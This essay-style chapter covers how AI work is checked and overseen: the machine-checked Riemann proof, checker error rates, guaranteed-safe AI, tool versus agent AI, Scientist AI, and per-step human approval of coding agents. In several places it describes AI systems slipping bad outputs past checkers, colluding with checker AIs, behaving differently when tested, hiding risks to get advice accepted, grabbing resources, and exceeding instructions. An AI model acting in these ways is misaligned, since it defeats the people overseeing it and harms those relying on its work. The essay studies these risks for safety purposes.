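On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Volunteers had ruled out four possible faults:

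| Possible fault | How they ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof exploits a bug in Lean | Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof |

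Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own checker, which cannot split the exported proof among processors, was still running that evening. A separate round of checks by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished on November 21 without errors, and later checks confirmed a version cut to 76,000 lines. The problem had been open for 167 years, and two checkers each took less than half an hour, so in mathematics the evidence strongly favours Christiano.

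Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks, so AI from Anthropic helped both to find the proof and to operate the checkers. This matters little here because the checkers are fixed programs and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves, though a less famous result would attract fewer volunteers.

The work needed a great deal of computing time but little access to the outside world. For Fermat's Last Theorem, an internal Anthropic model worked through a platform called prove2.me, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied many of the ideas that completed it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter on this division of work and dates the series of advances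 behind the proof from October 6 to November 16.

Checking the final proof, though, doesn't limit how an AI obtains computing time and other resources while looking for it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Its proof would pass every test in the table, so the operators of a proof-writing system still have to limit what the system can access while it works.

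### What mathematicians wanted from the proof

Alice's box would have returned a single bit, and mathematicians would have learned little from it because they had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Williams explains that they hope the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere, but with the box they would not have seen the proof.

The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, so people allowed a far wider channel than Alice did. Compiling Lean source code can also run code hidden in it, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export that contained only the proof. The dozens of volunteers who compiled the original files did not have that protection.

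Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three companies' AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. Aaronson reports on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI and had to ask the company's own model to assemble claims scattered through it. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts raw research data and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. People who rely on an AI to explain a verified proof are relying on an explanation that no proof checker has examined.

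A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a successful check of the Lean code does not show whether the written argument holds. Torres also reports Buzzard's warning in mid-November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

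A correct result can be harmful too. A valid proof that contained a fast method for factoring large numbers would pass every check, but readers could use the method to break much of the encryption that protects private messages and payments. The proof-only box would keep the method secret, but it would also withhold anything useful in the proof.

Alice's example has come true, but none of this answers Bob's question about saving the world. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky treats the Riemann proof as a warning. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If so, checkable research could make later systems more dangerous even when every result is safe to accept. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the skills behind the proof don't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and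 coding.

### Tests instead of proofs

Most software comes without a proof that it is correct, so programmers test it by running it on examples. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a large case of this. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Claude translated its roughly 535,000 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

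The new version had to pass the project's existing tests. Translation suits this kind of checking unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. A team building something new has to write down the intended behaviour first, and may get it wrong.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. If a program accepts any 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one, a billion random tests would have less than one chance in ten billion of finding it. Accidental bugs are rarely so well hidden, so tests are good evidence about honest mistakes. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, because a programmer could easily write a back door that is this hard to find.

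A programming agent also needs more access than Alice's AI because it has to edit files and run commands. Its operators can confine it to a copy of the project and decide later whether to release the new version. The agent then has broad freedom inside the copy without any authority over the software customers use.

### How many bad results get through

Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted results that are bad. Let *p* be the share of all outputs that are bad, *b* the chance that the checker passes a bad one, and *g* the chance that it passes a good one. Then

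share of accepted outputs that are bad = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are bad, and that a checker passes 99% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the checker passes 8,910 of the 9,000 good ones and 10 of the 1,000 bad ones. Only about 0.1% of the 8,920 accepted outputs are bad, so the accepted results are reliable even though the system itself is still fairly unreliable.

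Suppose the system learns to make bad outputs that pass half the time. If it still produces 1,000 bad outputs, 500 get through, and about 5% of the accepted outputs are bad. The checker hasn't changed and still passes 99% of good outputs, so users who look only at that rate would notice nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If each new bad output has an independent 1% chance of passing, a system that submits 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Operators can limit the number of attempts or investigate what produced the rejected ones. A sound proof checker is much less vulnerable, because repeated attempts cannot make a false statement provable.

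Adding another checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each pass half of the bad outputs would together pass a quarter, cutting the share of bad results from about 5% to just under 3%. If the same trick gets a bad output past both, the second checker adds nothing. The Riemann proof went through checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, which makes a shared bug unlikely.

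A strict checker can also reject much of the good work. If it passed only 20% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, more than 99% of the accepted outputs would still be good, but users would lose four fifths of the good work. They could stay under a tight cap on harm, but V(h) would fall because they would lose so much of the benefit.

How much risk is tolerable depends on how much harm a bad output could do. A web designer might accept one faulty page in twenty, but nobody should accept that rate for designs that could start an epidemic.

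### Where checking weakens

Checking works less well when results take years to appear, when people disagree about what counts as success, or when nobody can test a result before relying on it.

Medicine has the first of these problems. Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs still need clinical trials, which take years, and even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Regulators can partly address this by starting with a few volunteers and watching for problems after approval. The AI needs no more authority in the meantime, so the main drawback of checking is delay.

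A government cannot run the same decade twice, once with a new tax and once without. It can sometimes try a policy in a few towns, but a trial may not show what happens when the whole country changes its behaviour. Voters also disagree about how to weigh growth against equality or security against freedom, so there may be no single right answer to check against. When a policy's consequences will take fifty years to arrive, officials deciding whether to adopt it can examine only the argument for it. An AI that was good at writing convincing arguments would be more likely to get its policies adopted, whether or not they were sound.

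Alignment research is partly checkable. Other scientists can repeat an experiment, verify a theorem, or plant a flaw in a model and see whether a new method finds it. Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour this way before any system is dangerous. But they also need to know whether a method will keep working on systems far more capable than the ones they tested. A good test result might mean the method works, or that the AI recognized the test and behaved accordingly. Yudkowsky's objections are strongest here, because the AI that produced the research may be the kind of system whose honesty is in doubt.

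One way to check an AI's work is to use another AI. "AGI Ruin" warns that sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate against the people using them, for example if the checker let a dangerous design through in return for a share of the gains. Present-day systems can still be useful reviewers. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that readers using various AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Experts could confirm those problems themselves, so they did not have to rely on the AI's judgment.

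### Proofs about physical plans

Some researchers want to extend machine-checked proof from mathematics to actions in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a method with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

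An AI that nobody trusts could then write a plan, and people would carry it out only if a valid proof came with it.

Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to build the tools for this. Under the original design, experts and AI would together model a particular system, such as an electricity grid. An AI would find a way to control it and prove that the controls were safe. A monitor would compare the real system with the model and switch to a simpler backup if the two no longer matched.

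For a power grid, the specification might require that the frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The proof might assume that demand never jumps by more than a certain amount and that every power station responds within a few seconds. A cyberattack that shut down ten stations at once would violate the second assumption, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the frequency stays within those limits.

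Errors in the model can easily matter more than the figure in the proof. Suppose the proof limits the chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If every such omission could lead to disaster, the real limit is about 1 in 100, and a better proof would barely change it.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this problem is severe for the threats people worry about most. Mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and people lack complete rules for systems as complicated as the human body and precise enough measurements of their starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would let a world model cover a range of possibilities and require the proof to hold for all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer plans will qualify. The number of qualifying plans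 may shrink gradually for well-understood machinery, but for a new drug or an economic policy, a range that reflects the real uncertainty might be so wide that no useful plan could pass.

The agency had intended to fund specialized AI systems that would use the programme's tools. General-purpose AI was improving so quickly that the agency chose instead to broaden the tools, which include languages for writing models and specifications. The mathematical results of 2026 support that choice, since Claude and OpenAI's models can already write very long formal proofs. Engineers still need measurements to find out whether the model matches the real grid.

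## AI that advises while people act

Many decisions, such as a doctor's choice of treatment or a government's plan for a flood barrier, have to be made before anyone knows the result. One proposal is that AI should supply predictions, designs and plans, while people make the decisions and carry them out. The AI would then have very little authority, however capable it is.

### Tool AI

The idea became prominent in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool, meaning AI that informs or assists people but does not act in the world on its own. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

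The writer Gwern quotes the critique at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including likely side effects and other good options. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky expected that they could run an advanced AI as a tool too. He saw no reason for such a system to trick anyone, because neither step includes an instruction to maximize anything in the world.

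Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* identifies problems with both steps. A planner can't score every possible action, so it has to search, and for hard problems the search takes great skill. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to write a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code, even if it only made suggestions.

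The summary is also hard to get right. If the AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, its users cannot work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. They could ask for plans that people understand, but the AI would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will die soon whatever happens. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

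Yudkowsky said that tool AI might be the right approach, but that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

### Many services instead of one tool

Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services instead of the single tool, and argues that an all-purpose agent would offer buyers nothing extra. People value an AI system for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. Developers can therefore set separate limits on each system's information, model size and computing power, and restart it from a saved state so that it keeps nothing from earlier tasks.

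Engineering design shows how several AI systems could work together. Suppose a city wants a footbridge. One system discusses the project with officials and turns their sketches into an informal description. Another translates the description into technical specifications. A third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and further systems screen the results and compare proposals. Then the city decides whether to build. The task has a fixed budget and a deadline, and none of the systems has the job of improving itself or changing the world beyond the bridge.

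Drexler expects these systems to stay on task because anything else they did would waste resources, and developers would optimize it away. This is plausible for behaviour that uses extra resources, but it doesn't cover a design that scores well by exploiting a fault in the simulator, which makes the system look more efficient. Drexler's scheme includes independent reviewers, who might catch such designs.

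Drexler also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The scheme makes dangerous agents less necessary, but someone could still use the services to build one, and Drexler thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

### Advice that isn't designed to win acceptance

An AI adviser can do harm by persuading people to take bad advice. Drexler traces this danger to what developers optimize the adviser for. If they reward it for actual results, it can increase its reward by hiding costs or exaggerating benefits to get its advice accepted. They could instead reward it for how good the result would be *if* the client took the advice.

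Suppose a plan is worth v if carried out and nothing if rejected, and the client accepts it with probability p. An adviser optimized for results tries to maximize the plan's expected value, p × v, while Drexler's adviser tries to maximize v alone.

| Advice | Chance of acceptance, p | Value if adopted, v | p × v |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A, described honestly | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Plan A, with its risks hidden | 90% | 10 | 9 |
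| Plan B, weaker but popular | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |

The first kind of adviser hides the risks of plan A, or recommends plan B if it can't hide them. The second kind recommends plan A and gains nothing by hiding the risks. It could offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and leave the client to weigh them.

If developers estimated v from the records of clients who accepted a recommendation, an adviser could improve its score by wording the recommendation so that only the healthiest clients accepted it. To prevent this, the developers would have to estimate what the plan would do for any client who followed it.

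Competition is a larger problem, and Drexler acknowledges it. Developers may do best by selling whatever advice customers find appealing, just as false news stories often attract the most attention. Drexler expects that, without some counter-pressure, the market will favour systems that manipulate people.

### Cancer research without a single agent

Drexler quotes a MIRI paper warning that a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. He answers that nobody would organize cancer research as one task for one system. Developing even a single treatment takes many separate skills, which different AI systems could automate and coordinate.

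| Part of the work | What AI systems do | What people authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Directing research | Compare proposals and manage projects | Major spending |
| Laboratory research | Develop techniques, model biology, run experiments | Experiments on living animals and people |
| Treating patients | Advise doctors and patients | Clinical use |
| Oversight | Describe the human consequences of a proposal and flag likely objections | The laws and rules that research must follow |

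People keep the decisions in the last column partly because laws and institutional rules already require it. Drexler thinks AI could also improve human oversight by directing people's limited attention to the proposals they would probably object to.

This approach can work without a complete definition of human welfare. Drexler compares it to translation, which AI systems do well although no one has formally defined a good translation. The comparison fits analysing tumour samples better than deciding which patients should get a scarce drug, a kind of choice that Drexler's scheme leaves to people.

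The AI systems in this example run experiments as well as advise. Karnofsky's tool would only make recommendations. Drexler lets AI carry out the bounded and routine steps, but has people handle the steps that commit large resources or put living things at risk.

### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build an adviser with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no ability to act.

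It has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities that take all the theories into account. Suppose three theories could explain why a drug has stopped working, and their weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. If a second drug would work with a probability of 80% under the first theory, 40% under the second and 10% under the third, the answer is

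0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54.

A system that relied on the leading theory alone would have reported 80%.

The design also separates what people write from what is true. When a sentence appears in the training data, the system learns that somebody wrote it and treats its truth as one possible reason they wrote it. Users could then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would probably say about it.

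Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help researchers, to act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's risky actions, and to help people work out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

In research, the system would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and both predict that a tumour will shrink in 90% of cases. Testing that prediction would not help scientists choose between them. If one theory predicts 90% and the other 10%, testing one case removes on average about 0.53 bits of uncertainty, just over half of the one bit needed to settle the question. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data, so the system would need to predict what each experiment would show but would not need to act.

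A user could still turn this adviser into an agent by writing a simple program that asks it for the next step toward some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. Bengio and colleagues accept that requests for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, and they propose using another copy of the system to screen the answers. They also say that defending humanity against a rogue superintelligent agent may require a safe superintelligent agent, not just an adviser.

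### Progress on Scientist AI by 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the next stage of the work, makes a mathematical case for safety. It describes a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded in training for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions by measuring which was more accurate in use, since a predictor could score well on that measure by making the world easier to predict.

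Their central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training could multiply that share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones up to 100 times as common, the chance of training producing one would be at most 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing a disaster would take many coordinated errors, and that training would not make them much more common because nothing in it rewards those errors.

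Before releasing an answer, the predictor would also estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of a particular harm, compared with withholding it. For example, an answer that raised the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would roughly double the odds. If the increase was too large, the predictor would return no prediction.

The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The data must also be prepared to separate facts from claims, and the paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. Whether the predictor would be accurate enough to compete with ordinary models depends on further assumptions that researchers still have to test. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests that if Scientist AI is technically feasible, people could also build an "Engineer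 AI" that follows established engineering practice and proves its designs safe, and that non-AI methods would check the proofs.

### Plans that are dangerous in anyone's hands

In their 2021 debate, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that a general AI could state plans without executing them. Yudkowsky thought this would not make much difference. He argued that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous no matter who carried it out, and that a weaker plan would be safe but useless.

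*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* traces the problem to the search for a powerful plan. Suppose a health ministry asks for a way to eliminate malaria within five years, and the AI proposes a gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes and makes them infertile. Hundreds of versions of the gene would work, but some would also spread to insects that pollinate crops. If the ministry mentions only malaria, nothing in the search favours the safe versions. The AI could therefore propose a harmful version even though it has no wish to harm anyone and the biologists who release the mosquitoes have good intentions.

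Having people carry out an AI's plan still provides some protection. They would carry out a plan that kills everyone only if it were so complicated or opaque that nobody involved noticed and stopped. This raises the level of capability at which an AI becomes deadly, the threshold X discussed earlier. How far it rises depends on the plan. The ministry could release the mosquitoes on one island first and study the other insects there for several years, but a plan to disable every rival AI project at once can't be tested this way.

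The ministry could also ask a second system how likely the gene is to damage farming. Bengio and colleagues intend their guardrail for this role. The check works only if the second system answers honestly and has enough knowledge of biology to recognize the danger. A guardrail less capable than the planner may miss what the planner has found.

Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that an AI that did science using only observations it had no part in collecting might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, though it would be more dangerous than one that did only mathematics. He objected that no pivotal act could rely on that ability alone. But cancer researchers don't need a pivotal act, and they already have large collections of observations that people gathered.

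### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that good advice from an AI tool may lead people to turn the tool into an agent. Suppose people ask it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool, which may be the most capable planner they have. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to make the tool an agent and give it that goal. The plan might also have the same effect less openly, for example by having people consult the tool constantly and always do as it says.

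A commenter objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that the instruction stops the tool but places no limit on the plan it suggests before stopping. He thought the argument clearly worked in simple invented cases, but that how far it applied to real systems was an open question.

The argument shows that people will receive this recommendation, but they can reject it. They can also rule it out in advance by leaving the AI off the list of available resources. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar for designing experiments, where the AI would treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. The less open version is harder to rule out because no single step explicitly calls for giving the AI control.

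People will very often accept an AI's recommendation to let it act, because the advice is good. If a company asks how to answer customers faster, for example, the AI may recommend that it answer them itself. If the advice is good, refusing it means giving up a benefit, and Gwern argues that this loss will usually be too great.

### Agents that earn more

Gwern gives two reasons why agents will replace tools. The first is that people slow a process down, so agents will make more money. If people account for a share *s* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

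1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*s*. Where a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, no improvement in the software can more than double the speed.

The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

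Gwern adds that customers usually want a result more than advice about how to get it. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky makes a similar point about ordinary software, most of which acts without the user's approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a computer reallocates its memory without notifying the user.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure towards agents to persist. His argument is strong evidence about what firms will choose, but weaker evidence about what large benefits require, because a firm may switch to an agent to save one salary. The formula also shows that the delay from involving people varies greatly between fields. Where people take up 2% of the time, removing them makes the process only about 2% faster.

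### Agents that think better

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. This holds whether the trade-off is large or small, so the argument depends on how much better agents are.

A medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear sometimes needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. Shifting measurements towards the treatments that prove hardest to assess can improve estimates by 50% or more, compared with dividing the measurements equally. Gwern finds the same pattern throughout AI, where systems improve when they can choose what to examine and how long to think.

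These choices differ a great deal in how much authority they need.

| What the system chooses | What it gains | Authority it needs outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a question to concentrate on, and for how long | Better answers for the same computing power | None |
| Which examples to learn from | Faster learning | None |
| How to design and tune a new model | A more capable successor | None beyond computing power |
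| Which databases and programs to consult | Knowledge it lacks | Permission to read and run them |
| Which experiment to do next | New and more useful data | None if people run the experiment |

Gwern mostly describes freedom to direct one's own thinking and learning. An AI could have all of that freedom and still leave every action in the world to people. The second argument is therefore much stronger against a completely passive adviser than against the rule that people decide what to do with an AI's advice.

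Training a system to choose its own data and computation makes the safety case harder, because the system learns to pursue goals, if only inside a computer. Bengio and colleagues want to keep goal pursuit out of the predictor. Their 2026 design puts any agency the system needs, for example for creative thought, into separate code that people can inspect and that the predictor screens for danger. No one yet knows how much intelligence the system would lose under this arrangement.

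### What the virtual biologist needs

Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to make major discoveries at least ten times as fast. It combines several powers, and the speedup depends more on some of them than on others.

Suppose one round of research takes 100 days. Reading, design and analysis take 30 of them, growing cells and waiting for results take 50, laboratory work by people takes 15, and choosing the next experiment takes 5. Suppose also that AI reduces thinking time to almost nothing and robots save 10 of the 15 days of laboratory work.

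| Arrangement | Days per round | Speed-up from time saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| People do everything | 100 | 1.0 |
| AI advises; people choose and run the experiments | 70 | 1.4 |
| AI also chooses the experiments | 65 | 1.5 |
| AI also runs them with robots | 55 | 1.8 |

These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would include a long wait for cells, animals or patients. Giving the AI more authority can't remove that wait, so a tenfold gain has to come mainly from learning more in each round. Scientists would have to learn as much from each round as they now learn from seven with the adviser, or from five and a half with the fully equipped agent. Either would require an extraordinary improvement in choosing and interpreting experiments, which depends on the AI's capability.

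Scientists could also run more experiments at the same time if they had more equipment, materials and labor, and robots would help a great deal. A research institute could approve a thousand experiments as one batch and let robots carry them out, without giving the AI its own budget or the right to hire. If the AI made more proposals than reviewers could handle, choosing among them would take much longer than five days, and the agent's advantage would grow.

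In medicine, the projected gains depend heavily on scientific judgment and laboratory capacity, less on letting AI order materials, and very little on letting it decide when to test a drug in people. If the virtual biologist only tells people which experiments to run, as Amodei allows, and they usually agree, the benefit is nearly the same.

### What the spread of agents since 2025 shows

Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. Gwern's prediction about what developers would build has held up well. But developers' reasons for building agents differ from case to case, and only some of them bear on whether advice would have been enough.

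The clearest support for Gwern's view comes from software. When Claude translated the Bun program, it could edit and run the code. If it had only suggested edits, somebody would have had to enter and test every change, and the work would have taken far longer. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports the second argument, since the model directed most of its own work. In both cases, Claude didn't need authority to act outside a computer.

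Although the protein experiments were large, they fit an advisory arrangement well. GPT-5 worked in six rounds, so a scientist who spent a day reviewing each one would have added only six days to the project. The robots made the large number of reactions practical, and would have been just as useful if a person had approved every batch.

A human manager could have asked the same model about prices, stock and opening hours, so Luna's shop does not show that running a shop requires an AI agent. To measure what the extra authority was worth, Andon Labs would have to open a second shop where the model only advises a human manager, and compare the profits. The comparison would also show whether the manager caught the model's mistakes or just approved whatever it suggested.

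## Human approval of each step

A common compromise between an AI that only advises and one that acts freely is to let the AI do the work but make it ask a person for approval before each step. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default until August 2026, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization similarly recommend that clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them.

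Approval makes harm less likely because a dangerous step goes ahead only if the agent proposes it and the person agrees. If an agent proposes a dangerous step in one job out of 100, a reviewer who catches 95% of them cuts the rate to one job in 2,000. A reviewer who catches 15% cuts it only to about one in 118. Either reviewer could still approve the worst step, so approval doesn't limit how severe the harm can be. By contrast, an agent with no access to a database can't delete it, even if its user is careless.

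### The time that approval takes

The formula behind Gwern's case for agents is Amdahl's law. If people must do a share *p* of the original work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job gets done 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*) times as fast.

| Share of the work people must do, *p* | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
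| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

When people do 10% of the work and the AI is already very fast, making the AI another ten times faster barely speeds up the job, but cutting people's share to 1% makes the whole job more than five times as fast. Requiring human approval of each step therefore sacrifices more usefulness as AI improves.

The law leaves out the time a job spends waiting for someone to notice a request. If a person takes ten minutes to notice each request and ten seconds to approve it, 30 approvals take five minutes of the person's attention but delay the job by about five hours. Someone who supervises several agents can keep all of them fairly busy, so the delay matters most when a single job is urgent.

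### A test of 1,053 reviewers

People who approve steps don't necessarily examine them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that compared human approval with automated review by a separate AI model. The model checks each proposed action and blocks any that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

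The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check did equally well throughout. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

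Using the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which were the only ones where human review could add protection.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the individual actions that Claude Code asks about but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most actions are safe. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them, though a user may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

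Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone protecting a real company's database might check requests more carefully. The decline over a session may also have happened partly because the fastest clickers were the ones who reached 50 requests. Still, these weaknesses would have to explain a very large gap.

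Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But flagged sessions are unusual, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Business customers who adopted the automated check shipped about 25% more code changes. If saved time explained the whole gain, approval would previously have taken a fifth of their time. But these customers chose to adopt the check and may have been more productive anyway. Code changes can also be trivial or harmful, so the increase is weak evidence of how much value was lost by requiring approval.

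Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to deliberate attacks. Anthropic announced in October that the check would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

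### Approval fatigue

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval fatigue as a weakness that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have identified. As people get used to confirmation requests, they start approving them without looking.

Some users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effects clear. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code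 in the script to run.

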